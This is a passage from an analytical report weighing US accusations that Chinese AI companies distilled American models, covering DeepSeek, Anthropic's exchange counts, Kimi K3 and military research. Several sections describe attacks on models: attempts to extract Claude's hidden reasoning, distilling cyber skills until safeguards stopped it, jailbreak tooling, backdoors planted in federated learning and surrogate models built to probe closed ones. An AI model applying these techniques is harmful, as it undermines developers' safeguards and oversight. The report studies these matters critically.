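Fine-tuning can therefore stop a model from identifying itself as another developer's, whether or not its developer has copied anything. Microsoft's Phi-4 learned heavily from GPT models, according to Lee and colleagues, but it mostly described itself as a product of Microsoft, or of Microsoft and OpenAI together. They think its developers chose the data about its identity carefully. V3's higher rate of misidentification may mean only that DeepSeek was less careful with such data.

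Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such a clue. If E is the observation that a model calls itself ChatGPT, then:

odds of copying after E = odds before E × P(E | copied) / P(E | web text only)

Suppose that 90 percent of models trained directly on ChatGPT's answers sometimes make this mistake, and that 70 percent of carelessly tuned models trained only on web text do too. Under these invented figures, someone who thought direct training was 50 percent likely would raise that estimate only to 56 percent after seeing the mistake, because the mistake is common in both groups.

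### What similarity scores can and can't show

Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate how closely each model's answers resembled those of a reference model, on a scale from 1 to 5. They took a higher score to mean more distillation. With GPT-4o as the reference, DeepSeek's V3 scored 4.10, an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Phi-4 scored 4.05 and Llama 3.1 scored 3.63.

On a simpler measure, however, which counts the two-word sequences shared with GPT-4o's answers, V3 scored 0.220, barely above Llama's 0.213 and well below Phi-4's 0.277. V3 seems to structure its answers like GPT-4o but word them differently. It could have learned that structure from ChatGPT's answers on the web, or from human raters, who like the same kind of answer everywhere.

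On a set of mathematics problems with o1-preview as the reference, R1 scored higher than OpenAI's own full version of o1. Taken alone, this result looks more damaging, but Lee and colleagues also measured models that were certainly distilled, the students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The table compares these results.

| Model tested | Reference model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | o1-preview | 4.679 |
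| OpenAI's o1-mini | o1-preview | 4.676 |
| OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) | o1-preview | 4.498 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 (thinking version) | o1-preview | 4.425 |
| Llama student of R1, 70B | R1 | 3.783 |
| Qwen student of R1, 32B | R1 | 3.770 |
| Llama student of R1, 8B | R1 | 3.243 |

The known students resemble their teacher less than Gemini resembles o1-preview. Because the test gives real students the lowest scores, it can't identify a suspected one. Much of the gap is in the style rating, so differences in how the models laid out their answers may explain part of it. Strong models also tend to agree about mathematics because they get the same problems right.

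Lee and colleagues tried to validate the similarity measure by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. The model's score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after the first training pass to 4.22 after the third. This shows that the score responds to copying when a model was trained on the test material itself, which is a much easier case to detect than R1's.

V3-Base has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so the base model could have absorbed a lot of GPT-4's writing from the web but none of o1's. If R1 shares phrases and reasoning patterns with o1, as OpenAI told the select committee, they must come from later training data or from the two companies training their models in similar ways. OpenAI hasn't published the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how specific the shared phrases are.

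### The teachers on the government's list

The US government's most detailed accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled data and capabilities from twelve American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table gives the dates when the twelve models became public.

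| Teacher on the list | Public release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 or April 2025 | Unclear | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | Probably April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
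| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

OpenAI never sold models under the exact names "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

Taken literally, the passage is wrong. At least nine of the twelve models came out after R1, and three came out after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly used them. The list also omits o1, which OpenAI and others had suspected since January 2025 of being R1's teacher. The only listed models that could have taught the original V3 and R1 are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini, and none of them writes long reasoning traces like those that made R1 notable.

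The passage makes more sense if "R1 and V3" refers to families of models. DeepSeek kept both names for its updates, releasing a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews came out early enough to help with the May version of R1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have helped with V3.2, but only if collection continued well after mid-2025. The skills on the agencies' list, such as legal work, creative writing and agentic functions, also suit a company improving a general product better than one building its first reasoning model.

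Some people were suspicious of the May version before the advisory. FDD mentions developers' claims that it drew on Gemini but doesn't give their evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the release in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* on his blog TheZvi, wrote that DeepSeek's claim not to have distilled "now seems questionable". DeepSeek's denial in Nature doesn't contradict any of this, because it was about the original R1.

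The agencies may well have evidence they can't publish, such as intercepted messages or records from several American companies. But readers can check only the dates, and the agencies were so careless with those that the advisory can't settle what happened before January 2025. It does strengthen the suspicion about DeepSeek's later models, as does OpenAI's memo.

### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, a small fraction of what people thought American companies spent on such models. The low figure was one reason US stocks fell sharply after R1's release. The three agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek got through distillation.

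The $5.6 million figure for V3 is a calculation of the price of renting computing time. DeepSeek's report on V3 stated that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments, so it isn't what the company spent on developing the model. Many people who repeated the number left that out. DeepSeek later published a similar calculation for R1. It ran 512 Nvidia H800 processors for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and used another 5,000 processor hours to create fine-tuning data. That makes 147,000 processor hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per processor hour. At the same price, V3's $5.6 million would pay for about 2.8 million processor hours.

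Any fees for copied data would have added little to DeepSeek's training costs. R1's fine-tuning set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1. Buying all of the examples from OpenAI at that price would have cost about $259,000, less than 5 percent of the published training cost of V3.

The agencies' objection is stronger if "true cost" means what OpenAI spent to develop the teacher model, since a copier's own costs don't include that spending. But this applies to R1 only if DeepSeek did distill OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's low reported costs are compatible with the accusation, though FDD argues that the two contradict each other. The $5.6 million covers processor hours for V3 and would be the same whether DeepSeek's fine-tuning data came from its own models or from OpenAI's.

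## How large are the campaigns reported since, and how much do they explain?

The accusations about R1 included almost no figures. In 2026, Anthropic began publishing counts of the exchanges it attributes to individual Chinese companies, and its September totals were more than ten times those of February. If the counts are right, Chinese developers collected Claude's outputs on a very large scale, but the counts don't show how much this improved their models. US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, while some researchers think it gains them a few months in particular skills.

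### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic's February report named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, includes the June figures. In September, Anthropic published new counts for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek and added Zhipu and the electronics company Xiaomi. All the counts in the table come from Anthropic and cover only Claude.

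| Firm | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Main targets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the same 24,000 | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Part of the same 24,000 | Coding agents, tool use | Anthropic, February |
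| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Agents, software, long tasks | SCSP, citing Anthropic's June figures |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces, agents, software | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning traces, customers' requests | Anthropic, September |
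| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning traces, customers' requests | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning traces, grading, cyber skills | Anthropic, September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions, training data | Anthropic, September |

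The periods differ too much for a fair ranking of the companies. Most of the 45 days in Alibaba's June count also fall within the September count, so adding the two would count many exchanges twice.

The June count averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, the September count implies at least 122 million exchanges in the 56 days after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily traffic, or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

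The September counts alone add up to about 190 million exchanges. SCSP's report, published in October, leaves them out and gives a total of 44.8 million, apparently by adding the June figure to the 16 million that Anthropic reported in February.

Anthropic says it is highly confident about which companies were responsible. It relied on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. Its reports don't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the totals.

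The true volume could also be higher. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax secretly ran its own reseller of American models. Anthropic gives no count for either. OpenAI has made similar complaints, and according to Anthropic, Google published a tracker of adversarial distillation earlier in 2026. Exchanges with OpenAI's and Google's models would add to the 190 million.

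### The government's version

The US government had made a general accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities. Axios called these actors "China-backed", which is a stronger claim because a company based in China can distill models without state backing.

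The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. All except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's reports. The agencies say the six extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, beginning no later than the end of 2024. They also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed or supported the extraction. They don't explain the basis for this judgment where they state it.

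The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development, not a supplement to it. The scale shows how much effort the companies put in, but measuring what they gained would require comparing models trained with and without the collected data, and the advisory cites no such comparison.

Like the DeepSeek list, the list of models that Moonshot supposedly distilled has oddities. It includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published.

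### What Beijing and the companies answered

Chinese officials have said more in public than the accused companies. None of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. The Alibaba denial that SCSP mentions concerned a separate allegation about the supply of graphics processors.

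China's Foreign Ministry urged Washington to stop "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to an article in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had gone further in July, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

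The ministry is right that the technique is common. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, cites Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. But these replies don't address the charge that Chinese companies used thousands of accounts under false identities.

### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange can be a one-line question or a long step in a programming task, so the number of tokens gives a better idea of how much text a campaign collected. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has worked on open models, estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. His estimate, published in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in response to the February report, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

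His assumption may be too high for text that a student can learn from. A coding agent typically sends the whole conversation so far with every new step. If a session has n steps and each adds s tokens, the exchanges contain this many tokens in total:

s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1) / 2

The finished transcript has only s × n tokens. With 40 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the exchanges average 20,500 tokens, which is within Lambert's range. They total 820,000 tokens, but 780,000 of those are repeats. Only 40,000 are new, or 1,000 per exchange, and some of these come from the user or tools instead of the teacher.

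The table applies several assumptions to the September counts. The 5,355-token figure is the average length of an example in R1's fine-tuning set.

| Tokens per exchange | All five companies | Alibaba alone | Zhipu alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (new text only) | 190 billion | 151 billion | 3.4 billion |
| 5,355 (as in R1's examples) | 1.0 trillion | 809 billion | 18 billion |
| 10,000 (Lambert's low figure) | 1.9 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 34 billion |
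| 25,000 (Lambert's high figure) | 4.7 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 85 billion |

The agencies' figure of "billions of tokens" fits Zhipu's row but seems far too low for the total. If all five companies together had collected less than 10 billion tokens, the average exchange would have been only about 50 tokens long, or a couple of sentences. The agencies may have counted only text they could link to training. They may also have relied partly on older records, since they date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, months before the campaign Anthropic measured.

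Even the lowest estimate is large for fine-tuning. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open American model, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. By that standard, Alibaba could have collected a very large fine-tuning set of new text in three months. That set would still be much smaller than the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

### Why exchanges are not training examples

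Many of the exchanges served purposes other than training. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. It says DeepSeek did the same with selected users of certain coding tools. Such an exchange becomes training data only if the company saves and later selects it. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges.

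This forwarding may also have made some outside tests of the companies' models unreliable. Someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service in that period may have received some answers from Claude. Tests on downloaded weights don't have this problem.

Other exchanges processed data a company already had or tested ways to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu and says most of them cleaned up text that Zhipu had already distilled. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct the programming environments behind its users' sessions and judge the quality of answers. Another lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent more than 12,000 requests just to find out which methods would reveal Claude's reasoning, and most of them failed.

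A rough formula for the number of finished examples is:

examples = E × u × k / m

Here E is the number of exchanges, u is the share meant to produce training text, k is the share of that text that passes the developer's filters, and m is the number of exchanges behind each example. Suppose half of Alibaba's exchanges were meant to produce training text, 30 percent of that text passed the filters, and each example took five exchanges. With these invented values, 151 million exchanges would yield about 4.5 million examples, more than five times the size of R1's fine-tuning set. A campaign can therefore produce far fewer examples than exchanges and still yield a substantial dataset.

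Using a strong model to process training data can also be worth more than the number of tokens suggests. Lambert says most distillation uses many tokens from a strong model to refine existing data into a small amount of good training text. A grade may be a single number, but it can determine whether a student model is trained on a long answer.

### Where the strongest abilities come from

Researchers who doubt the "critical core" claim mostly argue that collected text helps before the stage of training that adds the most capability. A developer first pretrains a base model, then fine-tunes it on examples, then improves it with reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning brings "the real capabilities leaps". Beren works at the AI company Zyphra,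 which also distills other models because it is much cheaper than paying people to write the data.

In *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Lambert and Brand accept that Chinese developers train on reasoning taken from Claude and GPT, but they think this matters less as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. They also say that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, much as Apple's researchers found with their scaling formula. Lambert says that a leading open collection of reasoning examples still comes from an old 32-billion-parameter model, and that many attempts to replace that model with a stronger teacher have failed. If distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with the best Chinese models by training on their outputs, but nobody has done so.

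Both have a stake in the argument, since Lambert campaigns for open models and Brand works at Prime Intellect, which uses Chinese ones. DeepSeek's experiments with its own student models only partly support their view. A student model trained on R1's traces learned more than one trained with reinforcement learning alone, but R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued instead that distillation becomes more valuable as reinforcement learning grows, because a strong model can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert replies that a large training run involves perhaps 20 to 40 million attempts, and that having a model like Fable grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow.

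Anthropic's September counts weaken this reply's argument about volume. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges in three months are several times the number of attempts in such a run. Bulk subscriptions and stolen access keys, which the agencies and Anthropic describe, would also lower the cost. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude to judge its models' outputs and Xiaomi used it to produce data for reinforcement learning. Lambert's point about speed still stands, because a training run can't continue while it waits for grades. A company can avoid the delay by using the commercial model to grade a smaller sample and training its own grader on the results, but Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these companies did.

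### Did Fable 5 train Kimi K3?

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that came close to the best American models then available, on July 16, 2026. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", using an internal platform that could switch between methods of access, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs. AI researchers disagreed about whether the dates made the distillation possible.

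Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot had between two and seven weeks to collect its outputs and train on them. That is too little time for the outputs to have shaped most of K3's pretraining, but fine-tuning can be much faster. DeepSeek's last training stage for R1 took about 80 hours. K3 probably needed longer, but data collected in June could still have been used in its final stages. Chinese companies can also switch quickly to distilling a new model. In February, Anthropic said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

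The September advisory repeated the charge that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's report from that month doesn't support it. The section on Moonshot describes traffic that went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and weaker line of Claude models, and doesn't mention Fable. The report says that only one distillation case involved a model of Fable's class, and it describes Zhipu trying to distill Fable's cyber skills but giving up because of the safeguards. The government may have seen traffic that Anthropic couldn't, for example through another company's cloud service. But a company is usually best placed to detect the distillation of its own models, so the charge needs more evidence than the agencies have published. It is much more plausible that K3 learned something from Opus.

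Copying Claude's text would also leave much of K3 unexplained. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He cited Moonshot's statement that changes to the model's architecture, better data and better training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialized sub-networks, for each token. A student model can't learn this kind of design by imitating a teacher model's answers, although Anthropic says Alibaba has used Claude to help with research on model architecture.

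K3 also led Fable 5 on Arena's coding leaderboard. Arena's chief executive told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by distilling. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because a student model can outperform its teacher on a single task. Moonshot admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

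### Distillation as a substitute for chips

The case that distillation has a large effect rests partly on how few chips Chinese companies have. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China had 14 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese models nearly match American ones despite this gap, and the Brookings Institution has suggested that large-scale distillation may be part of the explanation.

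Distillation saves a developer computing power because the American provider's chips generate the training text. In February, Lambert described paid access to a model as one of the few ways a company short of chips can get more computing power. Anthropic, which supports chip export controls, says the rapid advances of the companies it accuses depend "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted.

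But China's developers have other ways to make up the shortage. A report by CNAS (2026), another American think tank, lists smuggled chips, foreign hardware rented remotely, Chinese-made chips and industrial espionage alongside distillation. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. If he is right, those chips may explain some of K3's strength, leaving less for distillation to explain. Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese developers' supply of chips grew substantially in the six to nine months before K3. They add that these companies have fewer customers to serve, so they can use more of their computing power for training.

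### The size of the gap

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. The gap varies by skill, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

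SCSP warns that a narrowing gap doesn't show that distillation narrowed it. Its chart, based on approximate readings of Epoch's data, puts the Chinese frontier 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind when R1 came out in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. In mid-2026, K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163. The gap was smallest only shortly after the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns, and it grew during a year in which they say the campaigns continued. Distillation could still have had a large effect, because American models were improving too and the gap might otherwise have grown more, but the chart can't show how large that effect was.

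Comparing companies doesn't show how much the campaigns explain either. In July, Lambert ranked Moonshot third in the world, Zhipu fifth and Alibaba eighth, but Anthropic attributes far more exchanges to Alibaba than to the other two combined. Sokhansanj makes a similar point about DeepSeek, which had strong models even though the February report attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July, but these came too late to have helped the V4 Pro model that CAISI evaluated in May.

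The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a gap in months also depends on how one measures it. Suppose the best American model scores 155 in January, a new one scores 160 in April, and a Chinese model scores 158 in July. The gap is six months counting from the January model, three counting from the April model, and about four counting from the point where a straight line between the two American scores reaches 158.

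### Estimates of distillation's share

No one seems to have published a measured estimate of how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. The closest is Lambert's guess on the July podcast that samples from an American model could gain a company "a few months on a specific domain". He based it on experience training models, not on an experiment.

Even that guess is consistent with both sides of the dispute. If distillation saved a company three months in coding, and its coding models were four months behind the Americans', they would otherwise have been seven months behind. Three months is a small part of the years of work behind a modern model, which fits Lambert's view that Chinese companies mostly build their own abilities. But it is a large part of the distance to the frontier, which is what the US government cares about. It is also about as large as the uncertainty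 in measuring the gap, so an effect of this size would be hard to see in public scores.

Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models already provide the same help. One such study could train one copy of a recent open base model on Claude's outputs and another on outputs from open models, then give both the same reinforcement learning. The difference between them would show what access to Claude had added. Lambert and Brand doubt that any company will publish such a comparison, because the company would have to reveal how it got the closed model's reasoning.

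## What do military and police developers gain from distilled models?

Chinese companies rarely say what they do with foreign models' outputs, but researchers at military and police institutions have published some of their own experiments. Two reviews drew attention to this work in July 2026. Reuters examined more than 80 papers and patents. Cheung (2026) examined dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, and concluded in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is distilling Western models for military purposes.

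Totals like these can exaggerate the amount of copying, because researchers use the word "distillation" for different kinds of projects. Some projects train a small model on the answers of a foreign commercial one. Others shrink a model the institution already has so that it fits into a camera or a drone. A third kind studies how to attack models or remove watermarks, with distillation as only one of the tools. Only the first kind can give a developer an ability that a foreign vendor wanted to withhold.

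### What the copied models could do

Three papers in Cheung's study describe researchers with military or arms-industry links copying a foreign commercial model. The clearest case comes from the PLA's Unit 96941 in Beijing. Cheung thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that branch's unit numbers begin with 96.

The unit wanted a tool that describes a piece of source code in one sentence. ChatGPT could already do this, but programmers would have had to send their code to an outside company. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls that unacceptable to "many organizations", and Reuters says outside services couldn't handle classified material. The unit therefore trained an open model with 350 million parameters on summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. According to Cheung,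 the unit found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

The unit's abstract follows an American one from two years earlier, in places almost sentence by sentence. Su and McMillan (2023), in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, give the same reason for avoiding outside services, use the same teacher and recommend a student of the same size. At the University of Notre Dame, they collected 2.15 million one-sentence summaries of Java code from GPT-3.5. They then used the summaries to fine-tune a model pretrained only on Java, which took 10.5 hours on a workstation. Fifteen programmers, each comparing 30 pairs of summaries, preferred GPT-3.5's 52 percent of the time and the student's 46 percent. When five other programmers judged summaries for 150 of the same pieces of code, the split was 56 percent to 43 percent. The student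 came close to its teacher on this one task.

Su and McMillan published their code and all of GPT-3.5's answers. The army unit could therefore have carried out its project without sending OpenAI any requests, so an account ban would not have stopped it.

The American experiment also suggests what the teacher contributed. Su and McMillan trained one student on 170,000 descriptions by human programmers and another on GPT-3.5's descriptions of the same code. Raters preferred the second student's summaries by 71 percent to 24 percent, although separate ratings for accuracy, completeness and concision showed no significant difference. If the army's version worked as well, the unit got a somewhat better documentation tool than it would have by training on human comments, and its code stayed on its own computers. Describing code rarely requires a refusal or an approval, so the missing safeguards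 made little difference.

The second case involves the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. In *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 reason through simple problems and trained very small models on its explanations. Four of the five researchers are at Xidian University, and the fifth was a master's student at a police counterterrorism laboratory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-3.5 and for one of the small models, which has 220 million parameters.

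| Task | GPT-3.5 | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (SingleEq) | 91.3 | 5.3 |
| Arithmetic (AddSub) | 91.1 | 10.1 |
| Arithmetic (MultiArith) | 98.1 | 12.2 |
| Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 79.3 | 8.7 |
| Working out a date | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| Following three objects as people swap them | 63.0 | 59.6 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Whether a coin is still heads up | 100 | 100 |

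The student learned tasks that follow a fixed pattern but hardly learned to calculate. None of the students in the paper reached 20 percent on any arithmetic set, yet Li and colleagues conclude that small models can acquire excellent logical reasoning this way. The smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1, about seven times as large, later did well in much harder mathematics, so the weak scores reflect the tiny size of these students more than the method. Cheung writes that the researchers corrected the teacher's weaker outputs by hand, but the paper describes a filter that picks out explanations with correct answers and shows them to the teacher as examples.

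The project was also very small. Eight explanations for each of the 3,235 training questions would make about 26,000, which would probably have cost less than $100 at the GPT-3.5 prices in the paper.

In the third case, researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the ordnance industry, used Claude to train a text classifier. According to Cheung, they proposed using it to monitor social media and moderate content. A classifier only sorts texts into categories, so it can't plan an operation or write software. But for censorship, low cost may matter more than general ability, because a censor can afford to run a small model on every post on a platform, but probably not a large commercial one.

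Cheung points out that Chinese journals publish such work one to two years after it is done, so these papers cover teacher models from 2023 and 2024 and show the least that the PLA can do. The warning is fair, especially since an army has good reason not to publish its best work, but it doesn't establish how much more the PLA can do. The published student models are far from a general assistant for officers or police.

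### Shrinking and attacking models

Much of the research on police uses involves no foreign vendor. Cheung describes how engineers at a smart-city institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense company, distilled large security models to run on the processors inside street cameras. The cameras can then pick out faces in a crowd in poor light. A distilled vision model can do the same on a drone, which has little room for computing hardware and may lose its radio link.

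Distillation lets a device recognize faces without relying on the larger model. It doesn't remove refusals, since a face recognizer doesn't refuse requests, and the developer already controls the larger model. Cheung acknowledges that most of the public-security research appears to distill Chinese models, but adds that many of those may have been trained using Western ones.

Much of the rest of the study covers research on attacks, and here the sources often don't fit Cheung's claims. The table compares seven claims with the titles of the sources cited for them in the notes.

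| Institution | Claim in the text | Subject of the cited title |
|---|---|---|
| University of Science and Technology of China | Concealing a model's origins | Planting a backdoor in a jointly trained model |
| Army Engineering University | Distilling ways to break safeguards into small attack tools | Review of jailbreak research |
| Air Force Engineering University and others | Training tools for "adversarial distillation" | Attacking a closed model with the help of distillation |
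| An institute of China Electronics Technology Group | Building tools for intelligence work and malware detection | Survey of language models in cyber threat analysis |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Hiding commands in pictures of tanks and warships | Attacking watermarks |
| PLA Information Engineering University | Removing watermarks | Classifying text on limited hardware |
| North University of China | Training a classifier on Claude's outputs | Hidden commands in military command systems |

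Cheung's notes for the last three institutions seem to be in the wrong order, because each title fits one of the other two claims. The record for *Research on Watermarking Attack of Deep Neural Network Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation, since it places the paper at the Information Engineering University of the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The claims may therefore be accurate, though Cheung credits each to the wrong researchers.

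The backdoor paper is a more serious mismatch, because it has nothing to do with hiding that a model learned from Claude or GPT. It is about federated learning, in which several participants train one shared model by sending in updates instead of data. A malicious participant can send updates that plant a hidden trigger, and defenses check for updates that stand out. According to Cheung's own note, the researchers used distillation to make the tampering less noticeable.

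The Air Force paper also seems to use distillation as a means of attack. An attacker who can't see inside a model can train a stand-in on its outputs and study the stand-in for weaknesses. The stand-in only has to be accurate enough to reveal those weaknesses. Cheung notes that a project on securing military data funded the work, and infers that the PLA wants distilled models in order to control all its military data and algorithms, but the title of a grant is thin evidence for that.

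These papers show that Chinese military researchers study attacks on AI models, but not that the army has obtained a commercial model's abilities. Cheung's overall judgment of distillation also varies, from "essential" to the rise of Chinese models in the summary to "not decisive" in the conclusion.

### State users who got Claude itself

The cases in Anthropic's September report involve real work rather than academic experiments. But the model used was apparently Claude, not a distilled model, because Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to it.

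A user with likely PLA ties submitted records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities, and asked whether the tracked person was behaving abnormally. Engineers working for a city police bureau built a tool that uses national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records. An IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Defense Ministry sent DeepSeek requests that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

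These cases don't show what Kimi or DeepSeek's own models could have done with the same requests, because the answers apparently came from Claude. Anthropic also doesn't say how Claude responded to the question about the person in Chengdu.

The forwarding also gave these users a good reason to avoid online services. Anthropic, an American company, ended up with Chinese surveillance data and Russian passwords, and the users had no way of knowing. If they had run a model on their own machines, nothing would have leaked, and Anthropic would never have learned about the work.

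SCSP reports documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. A diagram in its report shows a chain from a proxy reseller (a service that hides who is using a model) to an American model, then to a student model and on to state systems. SCSP cautions that it hasn't traced the whole chain for every model.

DeepSeek has been accused of collecting frontier models' outputs, and there are records of state bodies using its models, but no public evidence connects the alleged collection to that use. Unit 96941's work comes closest to documenting the whole chain from collection to state use, and its model only describes code.

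### A fallback without a vendor's veto

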